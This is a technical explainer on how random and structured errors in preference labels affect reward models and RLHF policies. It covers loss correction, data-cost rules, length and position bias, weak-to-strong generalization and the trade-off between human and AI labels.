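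A common alternative to the corrected loss is label smoothing, which treats each label as a soft label of 1 − e. Flipped labels already shrink the reward gap the model learns, and smoothing shrinks it further. For the pair in the table with 20% flips, the target gap is 1.05 with ordinary training, 0.59 with smoothing, and the original 2.20 with the corrected loss.

The correction breaks down as e approaches one half, because it divides by 1 − 2e. At a flip rate of 45%, the corrected loss in the example is −4.19 for a label favoring A and 5.81 for one favoring B. The average is still 0.31, but a learner needs a great many labels to estimate such a small difference between large numbers. At exactly one half, the labels contain no information and the formula divides by zero.

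The corrected loss is also risky at lower flip rates. The ordinary loss stops pushing the model toward a label once the model predicts that label with high confidence. The corrected loss adds a constant push of e/(1 − 2e) toward every recorded label, right or wrong, which is 0.33 at 20% flips and 4.5 at 45%. These pushes cancel across similar pairs, but a model flexible enough to fit each pair separately could be pushed toward every wrong label indefinitely.

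The correction can work well in practice. Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews using 10,000 comparisons, with a sentiment classifier as the gold reward. They flipped 40% of the labels and set the flip rate in the corrected loss to its true value. The table shows the average gold reward, where 1 is the maximum. The right-hand column shows results for a reward model followed by PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

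| Labels and loss | DPO | Reward model and PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Clean labels, ordinary loss | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 40% flips, ordinary loss | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 40% flips, smoothed labels | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 40% flips, corrected loss | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The noisy labels evidently still held enough information for this task, but ordinary training didn't use all of it. The task was easy, though, because the researchers had dropped pairs with nearly equal gold rewards, which left only clear preferences. A developer with real labels would also have to estimate the flip rate, which the researchers suggest doing by cross-validation.

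### How much data flips cost

Correcting the loss restores the size of the gap but not the lost information. Among n labels for similar pairs, flips multiply the expected lead of the better response by 1 − 2e, while the random variation around that lead stays roughly the same and grows with the square root of n. To make the lead stand out as clearly as before, n has to grow by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e)². Conversely,

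clean labels' worth ≈ n × (1 − 2e)²

If 30% of labels are flipped, 10,000 labels are worth 10,000 × 0.4², or 1,600 clean ones. If 20% are flipped, it takes 1,600 / 0.6², or about 4,400 labels, to match that. The noisier labeler therefore needs 2.25 times as many labels to be equally useful.

Chowdhury and colleagues derive the same factor formally. They prove that their policy's reward falls short of the best policy's by an amount at most proportional to 1/(1 − 2e) times the square root of d/n, where d is the number of parameters. The proof covers policies that are linear in fixed features and assumes the starting model's responses cover those features well.

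The rule is an approximation, and it holds only if the errors are random and independent of one another and the amount of data is what limits the learner. A model too small to represent the preference, for example, gains little from cleaner labels.

The rule is most accurate for pairs where people are nearly evenly split. A formula in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026), which studies models that score single steps of reasoning, shows why. When the clean preference is 50–50, the label is already random, so flips add no noise to its effect on training. When the preference is 90–10, 30% flips multiply the noise by about 2.5. For measuring the size of the gap on such pairs, 10,000 labels with 30% flips are therefore worth about 640 clean ones, not the 1,600 the rule gives.

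Learning only which response is better takes far fewer labels when the difference is clear. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* that choices based on a reward model improve faster with data when preferences are far from even. Im and Li (2025) extend the point to flipped labels in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* When the two kinds of example form tight, well-separated clusters in the model's internal representation, their bound on the error stays close to zero until the flip rate, e, is nearly one half. When the clusters overlap, the data needed grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2e)².

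Im and Li tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of statements about AI behavior, with ten runs for each setting. Accuracy held up at higher flip rates on the set whose clusters were farther apart. It also held up better in an instruction-tuned version of the model, which placed the clusters farther apart, and worse in a smaller model, which placed them closer together. The amount of label noise that training can withstand therefore depends partly on the model.

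### Experiments with deliberate noise

*Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) provides the most extreme demonstration, from image recognition. The researchers added randomly labeled images to a fixed set of correctly labeled ones. On handwritten digits, a network still scored above 90% with 100 random labels for every correct one. A random label has a one in ten chance of being right, so about 11 of every 101 labels were correct, compared with 10.1 if all of them had been random. If preference labels that choose between two responses were diluted in the same way, 49.5% of them would be wrong.

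Rolnick and colleagues offer the same explanation, that random errors cancel out. Within a batch of training examples, random labels push the network in different directions, while correct labels push it the same way. Larger batches made training more robust to noise, and when the researchers simulated an infinitely large batch, accuracy did not fall as the noise increased.

Their data requirements also fit the square rule. With 10 random labels per correct one, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels to reach 90%, and with 50 it needed about 10,000. Adding k random labels per correct one shrinks the signal by a factor of 1 + k, so the total number of labels needed should grow in proportion to (1 + k)², and the number of correct ones in proportion to 1 + k. Raising k from 10 to 50 should therefore increase the number of correct labels needed 4.6-fold, and the observed increase was fivefold.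 Clean labels still always did better than the same number of noisy ones.

A digit has ten possible labels, so even when most labels are wrong, the errors can be spread across different wrong answers. Something similar may explain a result in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), where models learned from automatic checks of their answers. Qwen models tolerated corruption of up to 70% of the training signal on mathematics and science, but Llama models, and Qwen models on graph problems, got worse at 50%. On mathematics, Llama fitted the corrupted answers almost as fast as the correct ones, and averaging does little to reduce the effect of errors when a model memorizes each example.

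To test how random errors affect reward models, researchers usually swap the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of pairs. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, did this on four public datasets with four base models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of labels flipped, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. These percentages understate the loss because guessing already scores 50%. For example, a model that falls from 70% to 63% keeps 90% of its accuracy but loses about a third of its advantage over guessing.

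Shen and colleagues also found that the predicted probabilities moved toward 50% as the noise increased, which is what the flip formula implies, and that few crossed that mark. On one dataset, flipping 30% of the labels even brought the reward model's confidence closer to its actual accuracy, because the model trained on the original labels had been overconfident.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, March 2026) measured both accuracy and score gaps. It first tested fifty annotators, who chose between pairs of responses. On some trials, the next page presented the rejected response as their choice and asked them to justify it. The annotators failed to notice 91% of these swaps, an effect psychologists call choice blindness. This suggests that annotators would rarely catch a recording error, but the study doesn't estimate how often such errors occur.

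Wu then trained reward models on about 160,000 of Anthropic's dialogue comparisons, with 0% to 50% of the labels swapped at random. For DeBERTa, a model with 86 million parameters, swapping 10% lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points, and accuracy stayed above 61% with up to 30% swapped. The average score gap between chosen and rejected responses shrank much faster. Wu estimates that it halved with 16% of labels swapped for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma-2-2B.

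If a reward model fitted the noisy probabilities exactly, small gaps between scores would halve when 25% of labels were flipped, and larger gaps would halve at lower flip rates. DeBERTa's figure fits that prediction, but Gemma's gaps shrank less than the formula allows. Each estimate comes from a curve through only five levels of corruption, and training stopped after one pass through the data, when the scores may still have been changing.

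The scores also came to depend more on length, with the correlation between a response's length and its score rising from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% swapped. (The paper gives conflicting figures for 50%.) Random swaps don't favor any length, so the change probably reflects what a reward model can still learn from a weaker signal. It can learn a simple feature like length from a few thousand useful labels, but needs many more to learn accuracy or relevance. Random errors can therefore make an existing bias account for a larger share of the score.

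These datasets were already noisy. Im and Li cite estimates that more than 25% of the labels in the same dialogue data are wrong. If those errors are random, the factors multiply, so 25% existing errors and 30% new swaps give 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, the same as a flip rate of 40%. Errors in the test labels also make the damage look smaller. When a random quarter of them are wrong, a true fall of 1.8 points appears as 0.9.

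### Why policies seem more sensitive

Experiments on policies seem less reassuring. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) used a gold reward model with 11 billion parameters to label pairs of summaries and dialogue responses. They added known amounts of noise to the labels, trained a T5 model with 770 million parameters using DPO, and measured its win rate against the starting model. Below 30% noise, each additional 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The policies still beat the starting model at 45% noise but lost to it at 50%.

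Much of this agrees with the results for reward models. In the table of flip rates, raising the rate from 0% to 10% removes 36% of the useful labels, while raising it from 30% to 40% removes three quarters of those left at 30%. Any measure of performance should therefore fall slowly at first and then steeply.

Accuracy falls especially slowly because reward models gain little from extra data once they have plenty. Shen and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that doubling a set of summary comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1%. Losing 36% of the useful labels is about two thirds of a halving, so at that rate it would lower accuracy by 0.7 points. Wu observed a drop of 0.9 points on different data.

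Accuracy also depends only on which response scores higher, whereas policy training uses the size of the gap between the scores. Gao, Alon and Metzler used DPO with a penalty weight of 0.5. At that weight, if a policy exactly fits the clean labels on the pair where 90% of them favor the better response, training multiplies the odds of that response over the worse one by 81. With 30% of labels flipped, it multiplies them by 3.8, and with 40%, by 1.9. All three policies would count as correct on this pair in a test of pairwise accuracy, but the one trained with 40% flips would write much like the starting model. This is also why the corrected loss could help so much in the film review experiment.

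Shrunken gaps are not the whole story, because noise also hurts best-of-n sampling, which uses only the order of the scores. Wu had a model write 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and used the corrupted reward models to choose among them, with the uncorrupted one as the gold reward. The benefit of choosing fell as corruption increased and vanished at 50%. Picking the best of 64 depends on small differences among the top few responses, and those are the first differences that noisy training blurs. (A policy can also exploit errors in the scores, which is a separate problem.)

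Gao, Alon and Metzler found that a stronger KL penalty and more dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, did not reliably help against label noise. Keeping only the pairs with a large gap in gold reward helped when errors were concentrated on close pairs, but not when labels were flipped at random, because random flips are just as common among clear pairs as among close ones. Afzali and colleagues did benefit from keeping a small model's most confident labels, which therefore suggests that the model's errors were not purely random.

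### Making up for noise with more labels

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) measured how quickly performance improves with extra labels, using up to 300,000 comparisons. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the labels and served as the gold reward, and the learners had between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. Each learner's performance was the highest gold reward it could achieve by choosing among up to 8,192 responses. The gain over the average response grew roughly with the square root of log(M), where M is the number of comparisons.

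They repeated the experiment with the smaller learners and noisy labels, 33.6% of which differed from the clean ones. The same curve still fit the results, though slightly less closely. They drew each noisy label from the Bradley–Terry probabilities rather than flipping labels at a uniform rate, so errors were more common when two responses had similar gold rewards. They suggest that results with noisy labels follow the same curve but need more comparisons to show it clearly, though they do not estimate how many more.

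Combining their curve with the flip rule gives a rough estimate of the effect of random errors. With 30% of labels flipped, 300,000 labels are worth about 48,000 clean ones. On the square-root-of-log curve, 48,000 clean comparisons give about three quarters of the improvement that comes from increasing the dataset from 600 to 300,000 clean comparisons. Recovering the last quarter would take 6.25 times as many noisy labels, or nearly 1.9 million.

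For a developer choosing between labelers, price can matter more than the flip rate. At the prices Lee and colleagues estimated, 10,000 AI labels cost about $600, while 4,400 human labels cost about $3,000. If 30% of the AI labels and 20% of the human labels were flipped, and the AI's errors were random, the two sets would be equally useful, but the AI labels would cost a fifth as much.

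## Structured errors: which ones a reward model inherits and which it drops

Averaging removes random errors because the better response still gets most of the labels in every kind of comparison. When errors depend on content, the worse response can get most of the labels in some kinds of comparison, and extra labels there only reinforce the reward model's error.

To state this exactly, replace the single flip rate e with a function e(x), the probability that an error reverses the label on comparison x, where x stands for the prompt and the two responses. Errors are random if e(x) is the same for every comparison. If it varies, the noise is content-dependent and the errors are structured. The formula for random flips still holds, one comparison at a time:

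observed probability − 1/2 = (1 − 2e(x)) × (p(x) − 1/2)

Wherever e(x) is above 1/2, the first factor is negative and the labels lean toward the worse response.

Overall accuracy isn't enough to tell whether a labeler's errors will have this effect. Each of the three invented labelers below is correct 80% of the time. The better response is the shorter one in a quarter of the pairs, and clean labels always favor the better response. The last column assumes unlimited labels and a learner flexible enough to follow the majority label in each group of pairs.

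| Labeler | Errors when the better response is shorter | Errors on other pairs | Labeler's accuracy | Learner's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No length bias | 20% | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| Mild length bias | 44% | 12% | 80% | 100% |
| Stronger length bias | 56% | 8% | 80% | 75% |

The learner in the last row is less accurate than its labeler. The labeler got 44% of the difficult pairs right, but those correct labels were in the minority, so training averaged them out as if they were noise.

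The result also depends on the learner. Suppose another learner can recognize the better response but has no information about length. It can't tell the two groups of pairs apart, so the same label errors are effectively random for it. It pools the pairs, finds that 80% of the labels favor the better response, and gets every pair right.

### Splitting the labeler's error in two

The mathematics is simplest when the labels are numerical scores, the learner's score is a weighted sum of fixed features, and training minimizes the average squared difference between the two. The learner then inherits the part of the labeler's error that its features can represent and drops the rest.

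For example, code each response as +1 or −1 for being correct, for being long and for having an even number of words, and suppose that the three codes are unrelated. The true score is just the code for correctness. The labeler's score is

correct + 0.6 × long + 0.8 × even

The labeler's average squared error is 0.6² + 0.8², or 1.00. If the learner's features are correctness and length, the best fit to these labels is correct + 0.6 × long, with an average squared error of 0.36. The learner keeps the whole length bias but drops the oddity about word counts, which cancels out among correct, long responses because it adds 0.8 to half of their labels and subtracts 0.8 from the other half.

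A learner inherits a labeling error to the extent that the error correlates with the learner's features. If long responses had an even number of words more often than short ones did, the learner would inherit part of the preference for even numbers as a stronger preference for length.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned this idea into a theorem about how much a learner improves on its labeler. They define the misfit as the average squared difference between the trained learner's scores and the labels it trained on. Their result is

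learner's error ≤ labeler's error − misfit

In the example, the misfit is 0.64, and the learner's error is exactly 1.00 − 0.64 = 0.36. The proof is a version of Pythagoras' theorem. It treats the true scores, the labels and the trained learner as three points, with squared error as squared distance. Training picks the point closest to the labels from the set the learner can reach. If that set includes the true scores and is convex (it contains every mixture of its members), the angle at the learner is at least a right angle, so the squared distance from the labels to the true scores is at least the sum of the squared distances from the learner to each.

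The theorem implies, oddly, that the worse a learner fits its labels, the more it has improved on them. Charikar and colleagues found that the gain closely tracked the misfit in experiments on synthetic and real data. The exact result assumes unlimited labels and a learner that can represent the truth. Charikar and colleagues also prove an approximate version without these assumptions. Its extra error terms shrink as the number of labels grows and as the learner can represent the truth more closely.

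Li and Cai give the exact result when the learner can't represent the truth, for a learner that simply finds the best weighted sum of its features. Call the error it would make with unlimited clean labels its own limit. Then

labeler's error = inherited part + dropped part

learner's error = inherited part + own limit

gain = dropped part − own limit

A learner therefore beats its labeler only if it drops more error than its own limitations add. The paper's example compares two cases. In both, the labelers' average error is 5, with one component of size 4 and another of size 1, and the learner's own limitations add 2. The cases differ only in which component the learner can represent.

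| Component the learner can represent | Inherited | Dropped | Labelers' error | Learner's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The small one | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| The large one | 4 | 1 | 5 | 6 |

A learner can be more or less accurate than its labels, depending on how much of their error it inherits. If a single labeler has an error of 5, the learner's error could be anything from 2 to 7. A developer can't measure the inherited part without some clean labels.

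A less accurate labeler can therefore be the better teacher. Suppose one labeler has an error of 10, of which the learner inherits 0.1, and another has an error of 1.1, of which it inherits 1.0. The learner does better with the first labeler, even though that labeler's error is about nine times larger. Now suppose we average the two labelers' scores, and their errors are uncorrelated. The weights that minimize the error of the average put about 90% on the second labeler, and the learner inherits an error of 0.81. The best weights for the learner would cut that to 0.09. Li and Cai also simulated a set of labelers and ranked them by accuracy and by how well learners trained on their labels did. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.70 when errors spread evenly in all directions and 0.34 when they were structured. They leave open whether real labelers differ this much.

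### Where the exact results stop

The split is exact only when the loss is squared error and the learner's output is a best-fitting weighted sum of fixed features. Retraining only the last layer of a language model can meet the second condition, but many common procedures don't, including ridge regression, which shrinks its predictions toward zero.

When a learner shrinks its estimates toward zero, an error in the labels can cancel the error from shrinkage. Li and Cai give the example of a learner that outputs half the value of its label, when the true value is 1. With a correct label it outputs 0.5, for a squared error of 0.25, but with a wrong label of 2 it outputs the true value. Wrong labels can thus beat clean ones, but only by luck, since a wrong label of 0 would have raised the squared error to 1.

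The theory applies less closely to fine-tuning a whole language model because the features change during training. A large model can represent almost any pattern in its labels, so in principle it need not drop any of their errors. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, simply fitting a weak model's labels should reproduce that model perfectly, including its mistakes. In practice, training uses limited data and stops early, so the errors a model inherits depend more on what it learns in that time than on what it could represent.

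Reward models also use the Bradley–Terry loss rather than squared error. Li and Cai mention extensions of the single-labeler result to other losses but leave the general case with several labelers open. For reward models, the split is therefore best used as a guide to which errors will survive rather than to calculate the size of the gain.

### Position and length

Position bias is one error that a reward model drops. A standard reward model scores each response separately, and position is not an input. If A is shown first and B second, the gap between their scores is r(A) − r(B), and swapping them only reverses its sign. Representing a preference for the first position would require adding a constant bonus b to whichever response comes first, which no choice of scores can do.

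Suppose the true gap in favor of A is 1 and the labeler adds a bonus of 2 to the first response. It gives A a probability of 95% when A comes first and 27% when A comes second. The average is 61%, which corresponds to a gap of 0.45. The reward model still scores A higher and has learned nothing about position, but the position bias has shrunk the gap by more than half, as random flips would have done.

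The labels must also record the labeler's probabilities for this to work here. If the labeler reported only its more likely choice, it would pick the first response in both orders, and the two labels would cancel out.

Position bias stays harmless only if the order of the responses is unrelated to their content. If a developer always shows the newer model's response first, a preference for the first position becomes a preference for the newer model's style, which a reward model can easily learn. A reward model that reads both responses together could also learn the position bias.

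For similar reasons, a reward model can't learn circular preferences. If a labeler prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores can reproduce all three choices, so the reward model drops the circular part.

Length bias is different because length is a property of the response itself. A reward model can exactly reproduce the 60% preference for longer responses in the earlier example by adding 0.41 to the longer response's score. Suppose the shorter response is better by 0.3, so that 57% of clean labels would favor it. With the bonus, about 53% of the actual labels favor the longer response, and the reward model ranks the pair wrongly. If the shorter response were better by 1, it would still rank first. The inherited bias therefore reverses the ranking only when the shorter response is better by less than 0.41.

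The same reasoning applies to flattery or a confident tone, which a reward model can detect from a single response. Errors caused by the labeling process, such as those due to the order of the options or the labeler's tiredness, are easier to drop because the reward model's input doesn't include their cause.

PaLM 2 Extra-Small, the smallest labeler that Lee and colleagues tested, chose the same position both times in 56% of pairs when they swapped the two responses. Yet the reward model trained on its labels agreed with people more often than the labeler did, 66.4% of the time against 62.7%. This at first looks like a case of a reward model dropping position bias.

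But position bias probably doesn't explain that increase, because Lee and colleagues had already averaged each label over both orders, which removed much of the bias before training. The two accuracies also come from different test pairs. A proper test would be to train one reward model on labels from a single random order and another on averaged labels, then score both models and the labeler on the same pairs.

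The averaged labels may still have contained a stronger signal than 62.7% suggests. If they were no better than chance on the 56% of pairs where position decided the choice, they must have been right on about 79% of the rest. Soft labels would give many of these position-decided pairs values near 50%, so those pairs would have little influence on training. This could help a reward model beat its labeler, but the experiment didn't test it.

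### When neighboring examples correct a wrong label

A learner can also correct errors it can represent, if fitting them would make it wrong about similar examples. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan analyzed this for classification in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024). Because a classification label is either right or wrong, their results don't rely on squared error or a linear learner.

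Suppose a labeler wrongly rejects one clear, accurate summary but correctly accepts nine others much like it. A learner that treats similar summaries alike has to accept or reject all ten. It fits the labels best by accepting them, because that contradicts one label instead of nine, and so it corrects the labeler's mistake.

The formal condition, called expansion, roughly requires any sizable group of wrongly labeled examples to have enough correctly labeled neighbors. The learner must also usually give neighbors the same answer. The same argument can explain how a learner handles examples the labeler left unlabeled, since the learner can give them the same answer as their labeled neighbors.

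Neighboring examples don't help correct errors when a whole region is mislabeled. If a labeler rejects nearly every short summary, a short summary's neighbors will mostly have wrong labels too, and the learner will pick up the length bias described earlier.

Different learners treat different examples as neighbors. One model may represent two summaries as similar because they are equally long, and another because they make the same claim. The second model may place a wrongly rejected short summary near a correctly accepted long one. This may explain why a more capable model can correct mistakes that a weaker one repeats, even when both are trained on the same labels.

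### Learners trained by weaker models

In 2023, Burns and colleagues ran the best-known experiments on inherited errors, using models from the GPT-4 family. They fine-tuned small models on correct labels, then used those models to label data for learners that were mostly larger. The experiments covered 22 language tasks, chess puzzles and the comparisons that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

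Learners beat their labelers in almost every setting, but by very different amounts. On the language tasks, larger learners recovered more than 20% of the performance gap even with very weak labelers, and the largest often recovered more than half. On chess, recovery ranged from almost nothing with the smallest labelers to over 40% when labeler and learner were close in size. On reward modeling, it was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%. If a labeler were 65% accurate and the ceiling were 75%, a 10% recovery would bring the learner to only 66%.

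EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, later found gains over the labeler on all but four datasets, where every model was almost perfect, so weak-to-strong generalization is not limited to OpenAI's models. But it was weakest on the task that matters most for preference labels.

The reason for the poor result on reward modeling is unclear. A small model may judge responses by features such as length and tone, which a larger model can easily copy. The larger model may also have represented the preferences of ChatGPT's annotators less clearly than, say, the sentiment of a film review. Finally, the ceiling was the accuracy of a model trained on human labels, which may have gained accuracy by learning the annotators' habits.

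In the experiments, learners did copy mistakes. Their rate of agreement with their labeler was often higher than the labeler's accuracy, so they must have agreed with some of its wrong answers. Larger learners copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to fit them. Burns and colleagues varied the kind of error and found that learners improved more on their labelers when the errors were harder to imitate, as the theory predicts.

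They also added a loss term that reinforces the learner's confident predictions, even when they disagree with the label. With the smallest labeler and the largest learner, this raised the median recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the learner copied fewer of the labeler's mistakes. The term helps only when those confident predictions are better than the labels, and it sometimes made results worse when the labeler and learner were similar in size.

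Larger models don't always copy fewer errors. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* (2021) examined wrong test labels in widely used datasets. According to VentureBeat's *MIT study finds systematic labeling errors in popular AI benchmark datasets*, larger models' predictions reflected the pattern of wrong labels more closely than smaller models' did. One likely reason this differs from Burns and colleagues' result is that the training and test labels in such datasets come from the same process, so a model can learn that process's mistakes from a great many examples, whereas Burns and colleagues' learners trained briefly on fewer labels. Size helps a model both to avoid copying an error and to learn it, and which effect is stronger seems to depend on how regular the error is and how much data shows it.

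### Removing the wrong labels before training

A developer can also try to remove structured errors from the data before training the learner. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict, from a weak model's internal activations, whether that model's answer is correct. They trained it on one dataset with known answers, applied it to other datasets in the same format, and kept only the answers it rated most likely to be correct.

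The table shows average accuracy on five multiple-choice benchmarks. A 1-billion-parameter model labeled the data for the OLMo2 learners, and a 0.6-billion-parameter model labeled the data for the Qwen3 learner. The labeling models' own accuracies were 43.1% and 52.6%, respectively.

| Labels used for training | OLMo2-7B | OLMo2-13B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1 | 73.8 | 79.4 |
| Random selection of weak labels | 69.3 | 74.7 | 86.0 |
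| Weak labels with the highest confidence | 69.2 | 75.1 | 85.7 |
| Weak labels with the highest predicted correctness | 73.7 | 80.9 | 87.1 |
| Correct labels | 73.8 | 81.2 | 87.0 |

Choosing labels by predicted correctness did about as well as using correct labels. On these benchmarks, 98% of the labels that the network selected from the Qwen3 labeler were right, so it had removed most of the errors before the learner saw them. The weak model's own confidence was a much poorer guide, presumably because structured errors are often confident ones. (Confidence worked better when the researchers first showed the weak model five worked examples.)

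On mathematics, the selected labels were much less accurate, with only 69% correct. A learner with 4 billion parameters trained on them still scored 22.0%, compared with 19.6% when trained on randomly chosen weak labels, 22.9% when trained on correct labels and 10.9% with no training. Part of the benefit may come from the problems themselves, since Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that the network tends to select easier ones.

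Their experiments covered multiple-choice questions, mathematics and chess, where each answer can be checked. Extending the method to preference labels would require trustworthy judgments to train the network on. If those judgments favored long responses, the network would learn to rate labels with the same bias as reliable, and filtering would strengthen the bias. The method also worked less well when the researchers moved it to a different task format, so a network trained on exam questions is unlikely to help much in judging open-ended answers.

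### The dispute over raters' systematic mistakes

People in AI safety have long argued about how far these results generalize. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in the essay *AGI Ruin* (2022) that human raters make regular, predictable errors, so a system that learns perfectly from their feedback learns those errors along with their preferences. In an online debate that followed, critics cited Rolnick and colleagues' finding that image classifiers tolerate huge numbers of wrong labels. They added that the classifiers did well even when the wrong labels favored particular wrong answers, and that Burns and colleagues' learners kept improving as they got larger while the labeler stayed the same.

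Defenders replied that in those image experiments the correct label was always at least as common as any wrong one. When the most common wrong label became as frequent as the correct one, accuracy fell from nearly 90% to about 50%. A network that learns the most common label would behave this way, and it would get nearly everything wrong once a wrong label became more common than the correct one. The critics answered that accuracy had started to fall well before the two labels were equally common, so this rule could not fully explain the results. Limited data could explain the early decline, because the closer the two labels are in frequency, the more examples a network needs to learn which is more common.

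The defenders have the stronger argument here. A preference label has only two options, so the correct label is the most common one only where the error rate e(x) is below 1/2. In the image experiments, the correct label was still the most common or tied for most common, as with the 44% labeler in the first table of invented labelers. Yudkowsky's concern is with cases where the wrong label is the most common, as with the 56% labeler. *Working with Label Errors in NLP* makes a related criticism of the wider literature. It argues that most experiments flip labels without regard to the text, whereas real errors often depend on it, and that models are far less robust to real errors than those experiments suggest.

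The results of Burns and colleagues are harder to interpret. One participant estimated from their graphs that a typical labeler on the language tasks was right 60% of the time. The learner agreed with the labeler on about 90% of the examples the labeler got right and 70% of those it got wrong. The learner therefore disagreed with a correct label on 6% of all examples and agreed with a wrong one on 28%. The participant concluded that copied mistakes were already the main limit on the learner's accuracy.

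Another participant objected that the 28% can't all be copying, because some examples are hard for any model. If a learner trained on correct labels still missed 45% of the examples the labeler got wrong, those misses would make up 18% of all examples, leaving only 10 percentage points to attribute to the weak labels. The objection is sound. The graphs of agreement include no learner trained on correct labels, so they don't show how large the copied share was.

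For reward models, it matters most how often human or AI raters prefer the worse response more than half the time, for reasons that the reward model can detect. Neither side's evidence measures this, though length bias shows that such cases exist. Yudkowsky's conclusion also depends on the learner fitting the ratings perfectly, and the learners in these experiments didn't.

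## When a model's labels beat a single person's

The calculations so far have assumed that one response in each pair is better and that a label for the other is an error. But people can prefer different responses without anyone making a mistake. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats one person's label as a random draw from the preferences of a population.

Even without better taste, a model may have an advantage over a single human labeler. If it can predict which response most people would choose, it can choose that response every time, whereas one person will choose it only some of the time.

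### Agreement among people and with a model

Suppose 70% of people prefer response A. Two people picked at random both choose A 49% of the time and both choose B 9% of the time, so they agree 58% of the time. A model that always names A agrees with a random person 70% of the time. In general, if a share p of people hold the majority view,

agreement between two people = p² + (1 − p)²

agreement between a person and a model that names the majority choice = p

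The model's lead is (1 − p)(2p − 1), where p is the share of people who hold the majority preference. The lead is zero when people are unanimous or evenly split, and it peaks at 12.5 percentage points when p is 75%.

Carelessness lowers human agreement further. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) assume that a user chooses A with probability 1/2 + η(p − 1/2), where η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 (coin flips) to 1 (full attention). This is the flip formula with η in place of 1 − 2e. On the 70–30 pair, users with η = 0.8 choose A 66% of the time and agree with each other 55% of the time. You can't tell from a single label whether a vote for B came from a different taste or a careless click.

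On summaries, PaLM 2 Large agreed with the human labels 78.0% of the time when using the best of the eleven prompts that Lee and colleagues tried. They compare this with the 73–77% agreement among people reported in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), which is also the source of the dataset. The two figures were measured on different pairs of summaries.

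| Who agreed with whom | Pairs | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Labelers with each other | Training data | 72% |
| Researchers with each other | Summaries by one small model | 73% |
| Labelers with researchers | Summaries by the same small model | 77% |
| PaLM 2 Large with labelers | Pairs where the labeler was highly confident | 78.0% |

PaLM 2 Large's test was easier, because people presumably agree more often on pairs where a labeler felt sure. Choosing the best of eleven prompts on the same examples also inflates the result slightly.

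Even if measured on the same pairs, 78% agreement between the model and individual people, compared with 73% between people, would not show that the model has better judgment. If people agree with each other 73% of the time and the split of opinion is the same size on every pair, 84% of people choose the majority option on each pair. A model that chose the majority option on 91% of pairs would then agree with individuals 78% of the time. It would predict the majority better than one person's choice does, but the labelers were giving their own preferences, not predicting other people's.

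The majority can also be wrong. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) distinguishes how often a model is correct from how often it agrees with human annotators, and notes that many benchmarks have confused the two. If 70% of people prefer a confident but false answer, a model that picks it agrees with more people than an expert who rejects it (70% versus 30%).

Pairs that people disagree on are especially poor evidence of skill. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) found in experiments that models outperformed people where the correct label was uncertain, but the same models did much worse than people where it was certain.

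Newer models match careful people on some tasks. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated text-classification tasks from 14 political science studies with 13 language models and three doctoral students, all using the same written rules. All but one older, weaker model agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with each other. Models also disagreed most on the texts that divided the students. Nakamura, Tan and Yean attribute this to ambiguity in the texts and the rules, and clearer rules raised agreement. But a misreading shared by models and people would produce the same pattern. These tasks also had explicit rules for the right category, which preference labeling usually lacks.

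Some disagreement over preferences arises because people overlook things. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, researchers agreed with each other on 65% to 80% of comparisons, depending on difficulty, but on about 95% after discussing them. A model that labels better than one person working alone may therefore still do much worse than a few people who discuss the comparisons.

### Bias and variance

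Agreement rates describe one label at a time, but a reward model learns from many. Suppose it has n labels on similar comparisons and has to estimate the share of people who prefer A, which is really 70%. If the labels come from n different people, their average centers on the right value, with an expected squared error of

human error = v_h / n

where v_h is the variance of one person's label. For a yes-or-no choice with a 70% chance of A, v_h is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21.

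An AI labeler may vary less from one comparison to the next but center on the wrong value. If its labels have variance v_a and their average is off by b, then

AI error = v_a / n + b²

With v_a = 0.05 and b = 0.05, the labeler reports probabilities that average 75% and are typically about 22 points from that average. The table gives the square root of each error, in percentage points.

| Labels on similar comparisons | Typical error with human labels | Typical error with AI labels |
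|---|---|---|
| 4 | 22.9 | 12.2 |
| 16 | 11.5 | 7.5 |
| 64 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| 256 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| 1,024 | 1.4 | 5.0 |

The two are equal when n = (v_h − v_a) / b², which is 0.16 / 0.0025, or 64. AI labels are better when n is below 64, and human labels are better when it is above 64. Because the bias is squared, doubling it to 0.10 lowers the crossover to 16, and halving it raises the crossover to 256.

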